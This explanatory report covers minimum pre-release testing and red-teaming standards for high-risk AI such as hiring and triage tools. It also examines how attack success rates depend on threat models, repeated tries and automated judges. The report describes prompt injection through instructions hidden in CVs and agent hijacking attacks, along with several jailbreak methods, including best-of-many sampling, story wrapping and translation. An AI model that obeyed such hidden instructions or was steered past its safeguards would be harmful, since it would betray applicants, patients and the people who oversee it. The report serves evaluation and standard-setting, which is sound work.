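# Common Minimum Standards for Testing and Red-Teaming High-Risk AI Systems Before Release

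## What is tested before release, and which systems count as high-risk

Hospitals, employers, schools and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to treat first, whom to interview, whom to admit and whom to investigate. Pre-release testing examines how well such a system does its task and how it fails, before anyone relies on it. At present, a firm that sells AI for hiring or triage largely chooses its own tests, scoring rules and pass mark. Under a shared baseline, every firm selling a given kind of system would have to run the same minimum tests, score them by the same rules, meet the same pass mark before release and report the results.

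The standards would apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI whose use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A program that sets the order in which patients are seen in an emergency department is high-risk, while a film recommender is not.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Suppose one company trains a general language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how to answer questions and follow instructions. A second company builds a hiring tool on it by writing instructions for judging a CV, adding a rule that turns the model's answers into a score out of 100, and designing a screen that shows recruiters the ten highest scorers. A supermarket chain then buys the tool to fill its vacancies.

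The first company has made a model, and the second has made a system. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found the boundary ambiguous in many of them. They propose that the model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the way the program combines them), and that the system is the model plus everything else, including the components that handle inputs and outputs. In the example, the instructions, the scoring rule and the list of ten all belong to the system.

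The company that puts the hiring tool on the market under its own name is the provider, and the supermarket chain that uses it is the deployer. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe three ways a deployer may take on a provider's duties: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the supermarket instead used a general chatbot to rank its applicants, the third would probably apply, and the supermarket would have to carry out the tests required of a provider.

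### Which uses count as high-risk

EU law classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Many medical devices qualify this way. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and the duties for those uses apply from December 2027.

The nearest American category is high-impact AI, which Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, defined for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on areas such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to education and employment. The memorandum also lists fifteen categories of use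 that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

| Field | EU: high-risk | US federal agencies: presumed high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Eligibility for public healthcare; emergency patient triage; ranking of emergency calls; risk assessment and pricing in health insurance; medical devices that qualify by the product route | Medical functions of devices; diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; health-insurance costs and underwriting |
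| Employment | Targeted job advertisements; filtering of applications; evaluation of candidates; promotion, dismissal and working terms; allocation of tasks by behaviour or traits; monitoring of performance | For federal jobs: screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, discipline and dismissal |
| Education | Admission and assignment to schools; evaluation of learning; the level of education open to a person; detection of cheating in tests | No category of its own, though the general definition covers access to education |
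| Law enforcement | A person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim; lie detectors; reliability of evidence; profiling in investigations | Risk assessment of individuals; identification of suspects; crime forecasts; biometric identification; social media monitoring; bail, sentencing and parole |

The lists overlap heavily but differ in scope. The EU duties reach private companies and depend on the purpose the provider intends. Vought's memorandum covers only federal agencies' use of AI, so it does not apply to a private employer's CV-ranking tool. The American list includes crime forecasts, whereas every law enforcement entry in Annex III concerns a person or a piece of evidence, and a forecast of which streets will see burglaries next week does not obviously fit any of them. Some uses are missing from the European column because the EU bans them. The European Commission's *AI Act*,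 an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among the prohibited practices, along with predictions that an individual will commit a crime. Annex III still covers assessments of offending risk that do not rest solely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to judge or predict things about someone.

A system whose use is on the EU list is not always high-risk. The amended text of Article 6, reproduced in *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, exempts a system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Providers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt and must document that judgement before release.

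In its hiring examples, the European Commission classes a tool that scores CVs and produces a "top 5 candidates" list as high-risk, but not a tool that finds a free hour for the interview. The CV tool is high-risk even though recruiters may overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Vought similarly says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

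General chatbots are harder to classify. If a provider markets one as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not change this if the sales material showed the chatbot sorting applicants.

### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every system. For the hiring tool, it might be a thousand past applications with agreed answers about who was qualified. The main advantage of a benchmark is that anyone with the items can repeat the test.

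A benchmark of a few hundred cases can reveal common failures but often misses rare ones. If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with a failure rate of one in a hundred, 299 clean cases bring the chance of wrongly passing the system below 5 per cent. With a rate of one in a thousand, the same assurance takes about 3,000 cases, and a 520-item benchmark would show no failures roughly 59 per cent of the time.

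Kaur sets two conditions besides size. The test inputs must resemble what the system will meet in use, and success must carry over to cases outside the test, so that a pass shows more than that the system has learned to pass the test. A thousand applications for office jobs are a large enough sample, but the supermarket can learn little from them about how the system will perform for its warehouse staff.

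Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems to find weaknesses to repair. ChatGPT, which uses generative AI to produce text, appeared in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to then.

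Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, which for an AI project would include whether it needs AI at all, and that AI companies have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, observed the same narrowing at DEF CON a year later, reporting that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for typing hostile prompts into a language model (CSET, 2024). This approach doesn't suit many of the high-risk systems in the table above, because they are not chatbots. For example, a red team would have to tamper with arrest records to attack a reoffending score calculated from a list of prior arrests, since the system takes no prompts.

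A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but CSET (2025) cautioned that an unsuccessful one does not guarantee that there is none. Kaur would soften that caution, because a failed attack can still be evidence that a system is acceptable. If a method breaks nine in ten unsafe systems but only one in ten acceptable ones, it is nine times likelier to fail against an acceptable system than against an unsafe one. A method that breaks nine in ten of both kinds provides no evidence when it fails. These figures are illustrative, and finding the real ones for a red team would require first trying its methods on systems of known quality.

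In a trial under real conditions, the people who would use the system try it on the work they would use it for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a similar kind of test, which it calls field testing, with volunteers in realistic settings. According to NIST, the results can show whether, how often and for whom the system helps or harms. Only this kind of test will reveal problems in how people use the system, such as a recruiter who stops reading a list of applicants after the third name. But trials are slow and usually too small to reveal rare failures, and a bad system harms the patients or applicants who take part. Results from one hospital also may not apply to another.

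NIST has run all three kinds of test on the same applications. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* says that fixed prompts confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming tries to induce failures, and field testing examines effects in regular use. For the pilot, NIST (2025) scored chatbots on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts, 3.39 under red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A chatbot meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot had scores that rose across the same tests, from 2.29 to 3.55 to 4.29. The exact gaps should not be given much weight, because the meal planner's fixed test consisted of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Still, a buyer shown only one of the three scores would have judged the product's risk differently depending on which one it was.

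### Why a test of the model is not a test of the tool

Large developers test their general models for dangerous capabilities before release, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A reassuring result is useful, but it is almost no evidence that a hiring tool picks suitable people or that a triage tool spots a heart attack.

Two hiring tools built on the same model can treat applicants differently. One provider might instruct the model to mark down gaps in employment, which would push parents who took time off to raise children towards the bottom of the list, while the other might tell it to ignore gaps. Tests of the underlying model would not detect this difference, because it comes from the providers' instructions. A Chinese court applied similar reasoning in a criminal case described by Sun and colleagues. It convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing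 obscene material, and placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model's developer because components they had added drew out the behaviour.

The inputs also differ. A tester looking for weapons knowledge asks about pathogens, while a triage tool receives hurried notes about chest pain, some of them incomplete or wrong. Kaur's condition is that test inputs resemble real ones, so the weapons test cannot replace a test of the triage tool. More generally, CSET says that red-teaming only the model will miss failures that arise when it exchanges data with other services.

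Testing only the finished system can also miss problems in the underlying model. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have stayed embedded in the model, where changes to the service would not affect it. A provider that builds on someone else's model therefore needs information about that model as well as tests of its own product.

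### Process, performance and the four parts of a minimum

Rules about testing set either a process standard or a performance standard. A process standard requires a firm to carry out a step and record it, such as testing a triage tool before release and keeping the results. A performance standard requires the firm to reach a stated result, such as placing at least 98 of every 100 heart-attack patients in the urgent group (the figure is invented). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a scoring sheet with separate grades for each. On one row, an assessor grades whether the team has a process for evaluating the model under conditions like those of real use, and whether the model's performance carries over to real use, so a conscientious team with a poor model would get a good grade for process but a bad one for performance.

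Most requirements and standards so far concern process. Vought requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and to have a plan for stopping its use if it does not perform "at an appropriate level", which each agency defines for itself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records one published harmonised standard, a technical standard that firms can follow to be legally presumed compliant. It covers quality management, meaning how an organisation runs its work.

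This approach makes sense because the same process rule can cover both a CV ranker and a triage tool, while each would need its own pass mark. Setting a pass mark also requires agreement on the right answer, which is hard enough for a heart attack and much harder for "a good employee". The drawback is that two firms can both comply even if one's tool misses twice as many patients as the other's.

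An effective minimum standard has to specify what to test, how to score it, what result to require and who checks. For the hiring tool, testers would run the complete product on applications for the jobs it will help to fill. They might score the share of qualified applicants the tool puts forward, separately for men, for women and for people with disabilities, and someone would have to define "qualified". The standard would set a minimum share and a maximum gap between groups. The provider, the employer, an outside laboratory or a public authority could check the results.

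Leaving one part open weakens the rest. If there is a pass mark but no agreed test, firms gain by choosing the easiest test. If the test is agreed but the scoring is not, each firm decides what counts as a failure. Vought's memorandum settles the first part in outline and leaves the second and third to each agency. For the fourth, it requires someone from the same agency who did not help develop the AI to review the agency's written assessment of the system's likely effects.

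## How an attack success rate is computed, and why two red teams get different ones

An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a red team achieves against a system. If the team tries to make a system misbehave in 100 specified ways and succeeds in 30, the rate is 30 per cent. A hospital or employer choosing between two products often cannot conclude that the one with the lower rate is safer, because red teams make different choices when measuring the rate, and a single choice can change it by tens of percentage points.

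Suppose a red team tests the supermarket's hiring tool, which shows recruiters the ten highest-scoring CVs. The team first chooses its goals, such as getting an unqualified applicant into the top ten or making the tool reveal another applicant's address. It turns each goal into attacks, for example by hiding instructions to the model in a CV. It runs the attacks and collects the tool's responses. A judge, either a person or a program, decides which attacks succeeded, and the team combines these decisions into one rate.

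Most experiments on these steps have used jailbreaks, attacks that get a chatbot to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The effects might be larger or smaller for a hiring or triage tool, but the arithmetic is the same.

### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its own quantity (measurement validity).

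They explain conceptual coherence with a drug trial. Suppose 65 per cent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 per cent on the usual treatment. If the researchers counted survivors after two years for the new drug and after three years for the usual treatment, they could conclude little about which is better, and enrolling more patients would not help. Measurement validity would fail if the researchers used the same period for both treatments but one hospital's records listed dead patients as alive.

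A red team needs a threat model to say what its rate estimates. The threat model states who might cause a failure, with what aims, access and resources, and what counts as success. One threat model for the hiring tool is an applicant who submits a single CV and never sees the score. Another is a recruitment consultant who has a copy of the tool and can try hundreds of versions of a CV before sending one. The consultant will succeed more often. Both rates could be accurate, but a buyer who compared one product's rate for applicants with another's rate for consultants could not tell which product is safer. Kaur therefore argues that a harm rate depends on the threat model, how testers draw out failures, the scoring rule and the sampling, as well as on the model itself.

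### Choosing the goals

For one large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. When they sent the requests to chatbots without any jailbreak, the judge counted 31 to 52 per cent of them as successful, depending on the model. In a few categories, including adult content, the figure was 80 to 94 per cent. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

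Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that a chatbot could answer many of them without breaking any reasonable reading of the policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was for an explanation of how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. One was a clear violation to comply with, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The most common problem was that a request was phrased as a question about whether the chatbot could do something forbidden, rather than as an instruction to do it.

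A strict reader of the policy could therefore count eight of the ten requests as harmful, and a lenient reader only one. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, because most of the "successes" may not have broken any rule. The hiring tool's red team would make the same mistake if it counted every recommendation of a candidate with an employment gap as a failure.

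Even when every goal is harmful, some are easier to achieve than others. Suppose the red team achieves 60 per cent of its goals about disclosing personal data and 20 per cent of its goals about discrimination. The tool may be worse at protecting data, or the team may have written easier goals for that category. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They would accept the comparison if both sets of goals reflected what people ask of the tool, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of failure happens in real use.

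### Turning goals into attacks

A system can resist every known attack and still be weak against a new one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined this with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks using tools such as email and calendars. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks placed malicious instructions in data the agent would read, much like the instructions hidden in a CV.

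CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time against the model tested. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. A provider that ran only the existing attacks would have reported 11 per cent.

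An attack can also be run in many configurations, which may differ in template, number of worked examples or number of conversation rounds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that success rates vary substantially between configurations, but researchers often publish the rate for just one. The paper recommends also publishing how far the best configuration's rate exceeds the average, and the share of requests that produced an unsafe response in at least one configuration.

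The attack success rate also depends on how a team counts success across variants of an attack. Suppose the hiring tool's red team writes five hidden instructions and tries each one on the same 100 CVs. The best instruction works on 40 CVs, but at least one of the five works on 70. The team could report 40 or 70 per cent. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers have published both kinds of figure under the same name, "Top-1". The 40 per cent may overestimate how often the best instruction would work on new CVs, because the team picked it using the same CVs on which it measured success.

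### Counting the tries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. Some red teams give each goal a single try. Others count a goal as achieved if any of many tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the formula for clean benchmark cases gives the chance that all *k* fail, so the chance of at least one success is

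1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the attack success rate is 1 per cent for one try, 22 per cent for 25 tries and about 98 per cent for 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. If a standard capped the rate at 5 per cent without fixing the number of tries, a hiring tool could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method left the requests unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a program chose the one that looked most harmful for the judge to assess. The rival method searched for a string of characters to add to the request, then got a single response. The success rates were 0.89 for their method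 and 0.31 for the rival, and they concluded that theirs was more effective.

The 0.89 for Huang's method is a best-of-392 rate, while the rival's 0.31 is a single-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing them to comparing two-year with three-year survival. Huang's method may still be better, but showing that would require giving the rival a similar number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses under every setting. For the 13B model, the single-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are). But the best-of-49 rate rose as the responses became more random.

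Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 100 goals succeed on every try and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20 per cent whether each goal is tried once or 49 times. If every goal instead has a 20 per cent chance on each try, the single-try rate is still about 20 per cent, but almost every goal succeeds at least once in 49 tries. Higher temperatures moved the model some way towards the second pattern by giving a small chance of success to requests that had had practically none.

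Much of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from asking repeatedly, so some elaborate jailbreaks may add less than they seem to. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request, but gave the unmodified requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, the attack success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most were below 0.6. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two teams used different judges and the rerun used a temperature of 2.0, which makes responses unusually random.

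Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a smaller effect at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to the same Llama model. None succeeded when tried once, but when each was tried 100 times, their strictest judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42 per cent. Both experiments used small models that are now old, so the percentages do not describe current products. But a single refusal is weak evidence about any system that answers partly at random and that an attacker can query again.

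The number of responses allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues compared a jailbreak that wraps the request in a story with one that repeatedly rewords it. The story method scored 32 per cent with one response per request, and the rewording method scored 64 per cent with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the story method scored 66 per cent and the rewording method 16 per cent. This change also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

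The formula works for a single goal but can mislead when applied to an average. CAISI tried attacks for five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent for a single try to 80 per cent within 25 tries. If every goal had an independent 57 per cent chance on each try, practically all would have succeeded within 25 tries. Some goals must have been much harder than others, or the tries were not independent. A laboratory therefore cannot convert another laboratory's single-try average into a best-of-25 rate without the results for each goal.

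Either way of counting can be appropriate. A single-try rate suits an applicant who can submit only one CV, while a best-of-many rate suits the consultant with a copy of the tool. But buyers often cannot tell which rate they have. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers frequently defined the attack success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation.

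### Judging the responses

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so most large tests use a program as the judge. The simplest judges search for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", and count an attack as successful if they find none. Others use a language model to classify whether the response gave the attacker what they wanted.

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score attacks that translated harmful requests into languages less common in training data. The success rate was 96.0 per cent with a search for refusal phrases, 62.7 per cent with a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers, and 2.7 per cent with a language model that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. The translation attacks ranked first of eight methods under the phrase search and last under the language model. In one batch of 50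 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

Using the same judge for every product is not enough to make their rates comparable. Let *a* be the true attack success rate, the share of responses in which the attack really succeeded. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful attacks that it flags as successful. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly flags. Successful attacks make up a share *a* of the responses, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them, which contributes TPR × *a* to the reported rate. Unsuccessful attacks make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. With one response per goal, the rate that the team should expect to report is

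expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two equally safe systems, each with *a* = 0.5. The judge correctly labels 80 per cent of the responses from each system but makes different mistakes on each. Its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16 for system A, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 for system B. The table shows the calculation for 100 responses from each system.

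| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 50 | 50 |
| Successful attacks that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Unsuccessful attacks that the judge wrongly flags | 8 | 15 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Correct decisions by the judge | 80 | 80 |

System B looks clearly worse, although attackers succeed equally often against both. Testing more responses would only make a reader more confident in the false difference. If the team knows the judge's error rates for each system, it can solve the formula for *a*:

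*a* = (expected rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

This recovers 0.5 for both systems. But the team can learn those error rates only by having people label a sample of responses from each system. Chouldechova and colleagues say that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

Judges make different mistakes on different systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges against 6,642 human labels, found that one widely used judge correctly labelled 45 per cent of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58 per cent of another's. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models. The attack success rate was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, and 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet with a judge that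 used ChatGPT.

A judge's accuracy depends on the responses it is given. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same human-labelled responses. On a mixed set of 400, the best was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The judge that scored 45 and 58 per cent in the audit was right 88.3 per cent of the time here. Much of the gap probably arises because the audit labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. A red team cannot assume that a judge's published accuracy will hold for its own attacks.

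A judge can also produce a plausible overall rate while getting many individual responses wrong. Mu's second set contains 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people counted 73 as successful attacks. The published figures for one judge imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks. Its total was close to the human total only because most of its errors cancelled out. A provider that used this judge's results to decide what to fix would waste effort on the 30 false positives and overlook the 18 missed attacks.

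False positives matter most when a system is safe. If *a* is zero, the formula reduces to the FPR, so a system that never fails still gets a positive attack success rate. The best judge in Mu's comparison wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of unsuccessful attacks in the mixed set. An authority could not use raw results from a judge with that error rate to enforce a 2 per cent limit, because even a perfect product would be expected to exceed it.

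Repeated tries magnify the effect of a judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 100 has about a 98 per cent chance of flagging at least one in 392, if its errors are independent. A best-of-392 success rate near 98 per cent could therefore come from a system that fails once in 100 tries, or from a system that never fails but is scored by that judge. The audit found signs of this problem with an attack that allows up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, correcting for the judge's false positives moved that attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

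Judges can also be too lenient. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which describes tests of AI agents by government bodies from several countries, reports that two automated judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators and overlooked unsafe behaviour, which would make an agent look safer than it was.

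### Combining the results into one rate

Averaging success rates over goals gives every goal the same weight, however serious it is. The 57 per cent average in CAISI's test covered five goals, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. For the hiring tool, an average would count disclosing one applicant's postcode the same as rejecting every applicant over 50.

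The team must also decide what to do with attempts that never reach the risky step. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests of how agents handle sensitive data, run by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes left such cases out, and one agent met 80.2 per cent of the remaining safety criteria on one set of tasks. Counting those cases as safe would have raised the figure to 84.0 per cent by giving the agent credit for failing to reach the risky step.

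The same project shows how far results can diverge even when two teams try to run the same test. The institutes agreed on 12 office tasks, including passing work files to new employees without the sensitive information. They used the same three agent models, judge and criteria, but each built its own software to run the test. The requests were ordinary rather than attacks, so the results are not attack success rates, but the institutes produced them in a similar way, by choosing tasks, sampling responses, judging them and combining the results.

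On the six tasks Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3 per cent of runs in Singapore and 35.0 per cent in Korea. Almost all of its runs were safe in both places, so the gap came from how often it completed the task correctly. The two set-ups differed in the agent's tools, how a simulated user answered its questions and the maximum run length. Each place had only 60 runs, so chance may also have contributed. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

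If both institutes used identical software, that would remove some of these differences, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an identical procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. Even with the same procedure, a judge can make different mistakes on different systems, or one developer may have trained its system on the test items. The procedure also doesn't have to be identical, since a fair test of a system for harmful speech in Canada would need different test items in English and French, based on the same definition of harmful speech.

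### When a comparable rate is unnecessary

Many red teams look for weaknesses to repair, and they do not need a comparable rate for that. If one CV with hidden instructions puts an unqualified applicant at the top of the list, the provider knows that the weakness exists and can start fixing it, regardless of how many other attacks failed or how another team would have counted them. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of red-teaming from their criticism because it serves as an "existence proof" and can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure.

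A fixed procedure could make the search for weaknesses less useful, because a team that must run the same attacks in the same way on every product has less freedom to follow up a strange response. The two conditions apply once someone uses the results to rank products or check them against a pass mark.

One project can both search for attacks and measure how often they succeed, if it keeps the two steps separate. In CAISI's experiment, the red teamers searched freely for new attacks on one group of tasks, then measured the success rate on tasks they had held back.

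## Why firms choose different tests and different pass marks

A firm's choice of goals, attacks, judges and pass marks depends partly on its own rules, staff and commercial position. Most of the published evidence comes from developers of general chatbots, but firms that sell hiring or triage tools probably face the same pressures.

### Company policies define failure

To decide what counts as a failure, large AI companies often start from their usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a product. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes tests by outside specialists on topics in the company's policy, including child safety and election integrity. For a jailbreak test, OpenAI (2025) chose 60 questions in areas its policies prohibit. If two companies' policies differ, the same response can be a failure at one and acceptable at the other.

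Policies differ most where people disagree about the harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) separates contested harms, such as hate speech, from harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 research papers it classifies, 69 dealt only with contested harms and 19 only with widely rejected ones. Nearly any firm would count it as a failure if a hiring tool revealed an applicant's address, but firms are less likely to agree on whether the tool should mark applicants down for employment gaps.

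A scoring rule can also count the right behaviour as a failure. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions told the model to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described an emergency. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain advice. The rule counted this as a failure, although OpenAI considered it the correct response.

### Skills, time and access

Feffer and colleagues searched reports and news stories for recent red-teaming exercises and analysed six. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models that visitors attacked at DEF CON. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it could cover only what the organisers had made public.

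Some exercises used hand-picked experts, some used crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and some used language models to attack other language models. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some crowd members kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Most human testers could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, but some experts received versions without the usual safety guardrails.

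A team's language and culture also limit what it can find. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did most of its red-teaming in English and from a US perspective. Such a team could easily miss a hiring tool's mistakes with Polish school certificates.

These differences can reward weak testing. A provider that has two engineers test its tool for a week will probably find fewer flaws than one that hires employment lawyers and disability specialists for three months. If both publish an attack success rate, the first provider's tool may look safer.

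### Two traditions with one name

Security specialists use red-teaming to find what an attacker could exploit, but in AI the term also covers harm that happens without an attacker. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined red-teaming to include both security vulnerabilities and "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition left open which risks to look for, who should take part and how to report the findings.

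A security specialist might attack the hiring tool by hiding instructions in a CV. A discrimination specialist might submit pairs of ordinary CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Both could truthfully tell a buyer they had red-teamed the tool, even though it might pass one test and fail the other. Feffer and colleagues accept red-teaming as a broad label for useful work, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

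### Secrecy and selective publication

The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises, including one in which Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. No organiser gave the full cost, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, since a published attack can help the next attacker. Feffer and colleagues suggest that reports should at least name the major risks that the team knowingly left untested. That would give attackers little help, but it would let an employer know if, for example, nobody had checked the tool for age discrimination.

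Firms also have commercial and legal reasons for secrecy. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to an agreement. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan argues that such tests expose trade secrets, and that a firm that releases a product after a written warning has created evidence for a future lawsuit. This is speculation about why the deal failed, but other firms have the same incentive. For example, if a provider measures how much less often its hiring tool recommends women, a rejected applicant's lawyer would want to see the result.

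### Competition and release dates

Testing costs money and delays sales, and a firm that tests longer than its rivals bears the extra expense and delay alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a similar argument to the pace of AI development. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead.

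Pressure to release can also delay the publication of results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google said it had tested the model before release and the card was "forthcoming". The case is evidence that Google reported its results late, but it does not show that Google shortened its testing.

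Competition probably affects pass marks too. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have fixed the problems well enough. But Feffer and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend blocking it often lack the power to do so.

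### Nobody owns the finished system

Three companies may contribute to a hiring tool, and each has a reason to leave the final test to another. The developer of the general model does not know what others will build on it. The provider that sells the hiring tool cannot try it on every employer's vacancies, and the supermarket that deploys it may assume the product it bought was already tested. EU law places the main duties on the provider, but a small change by the deployer, such as a new cut-off score, may go untested.

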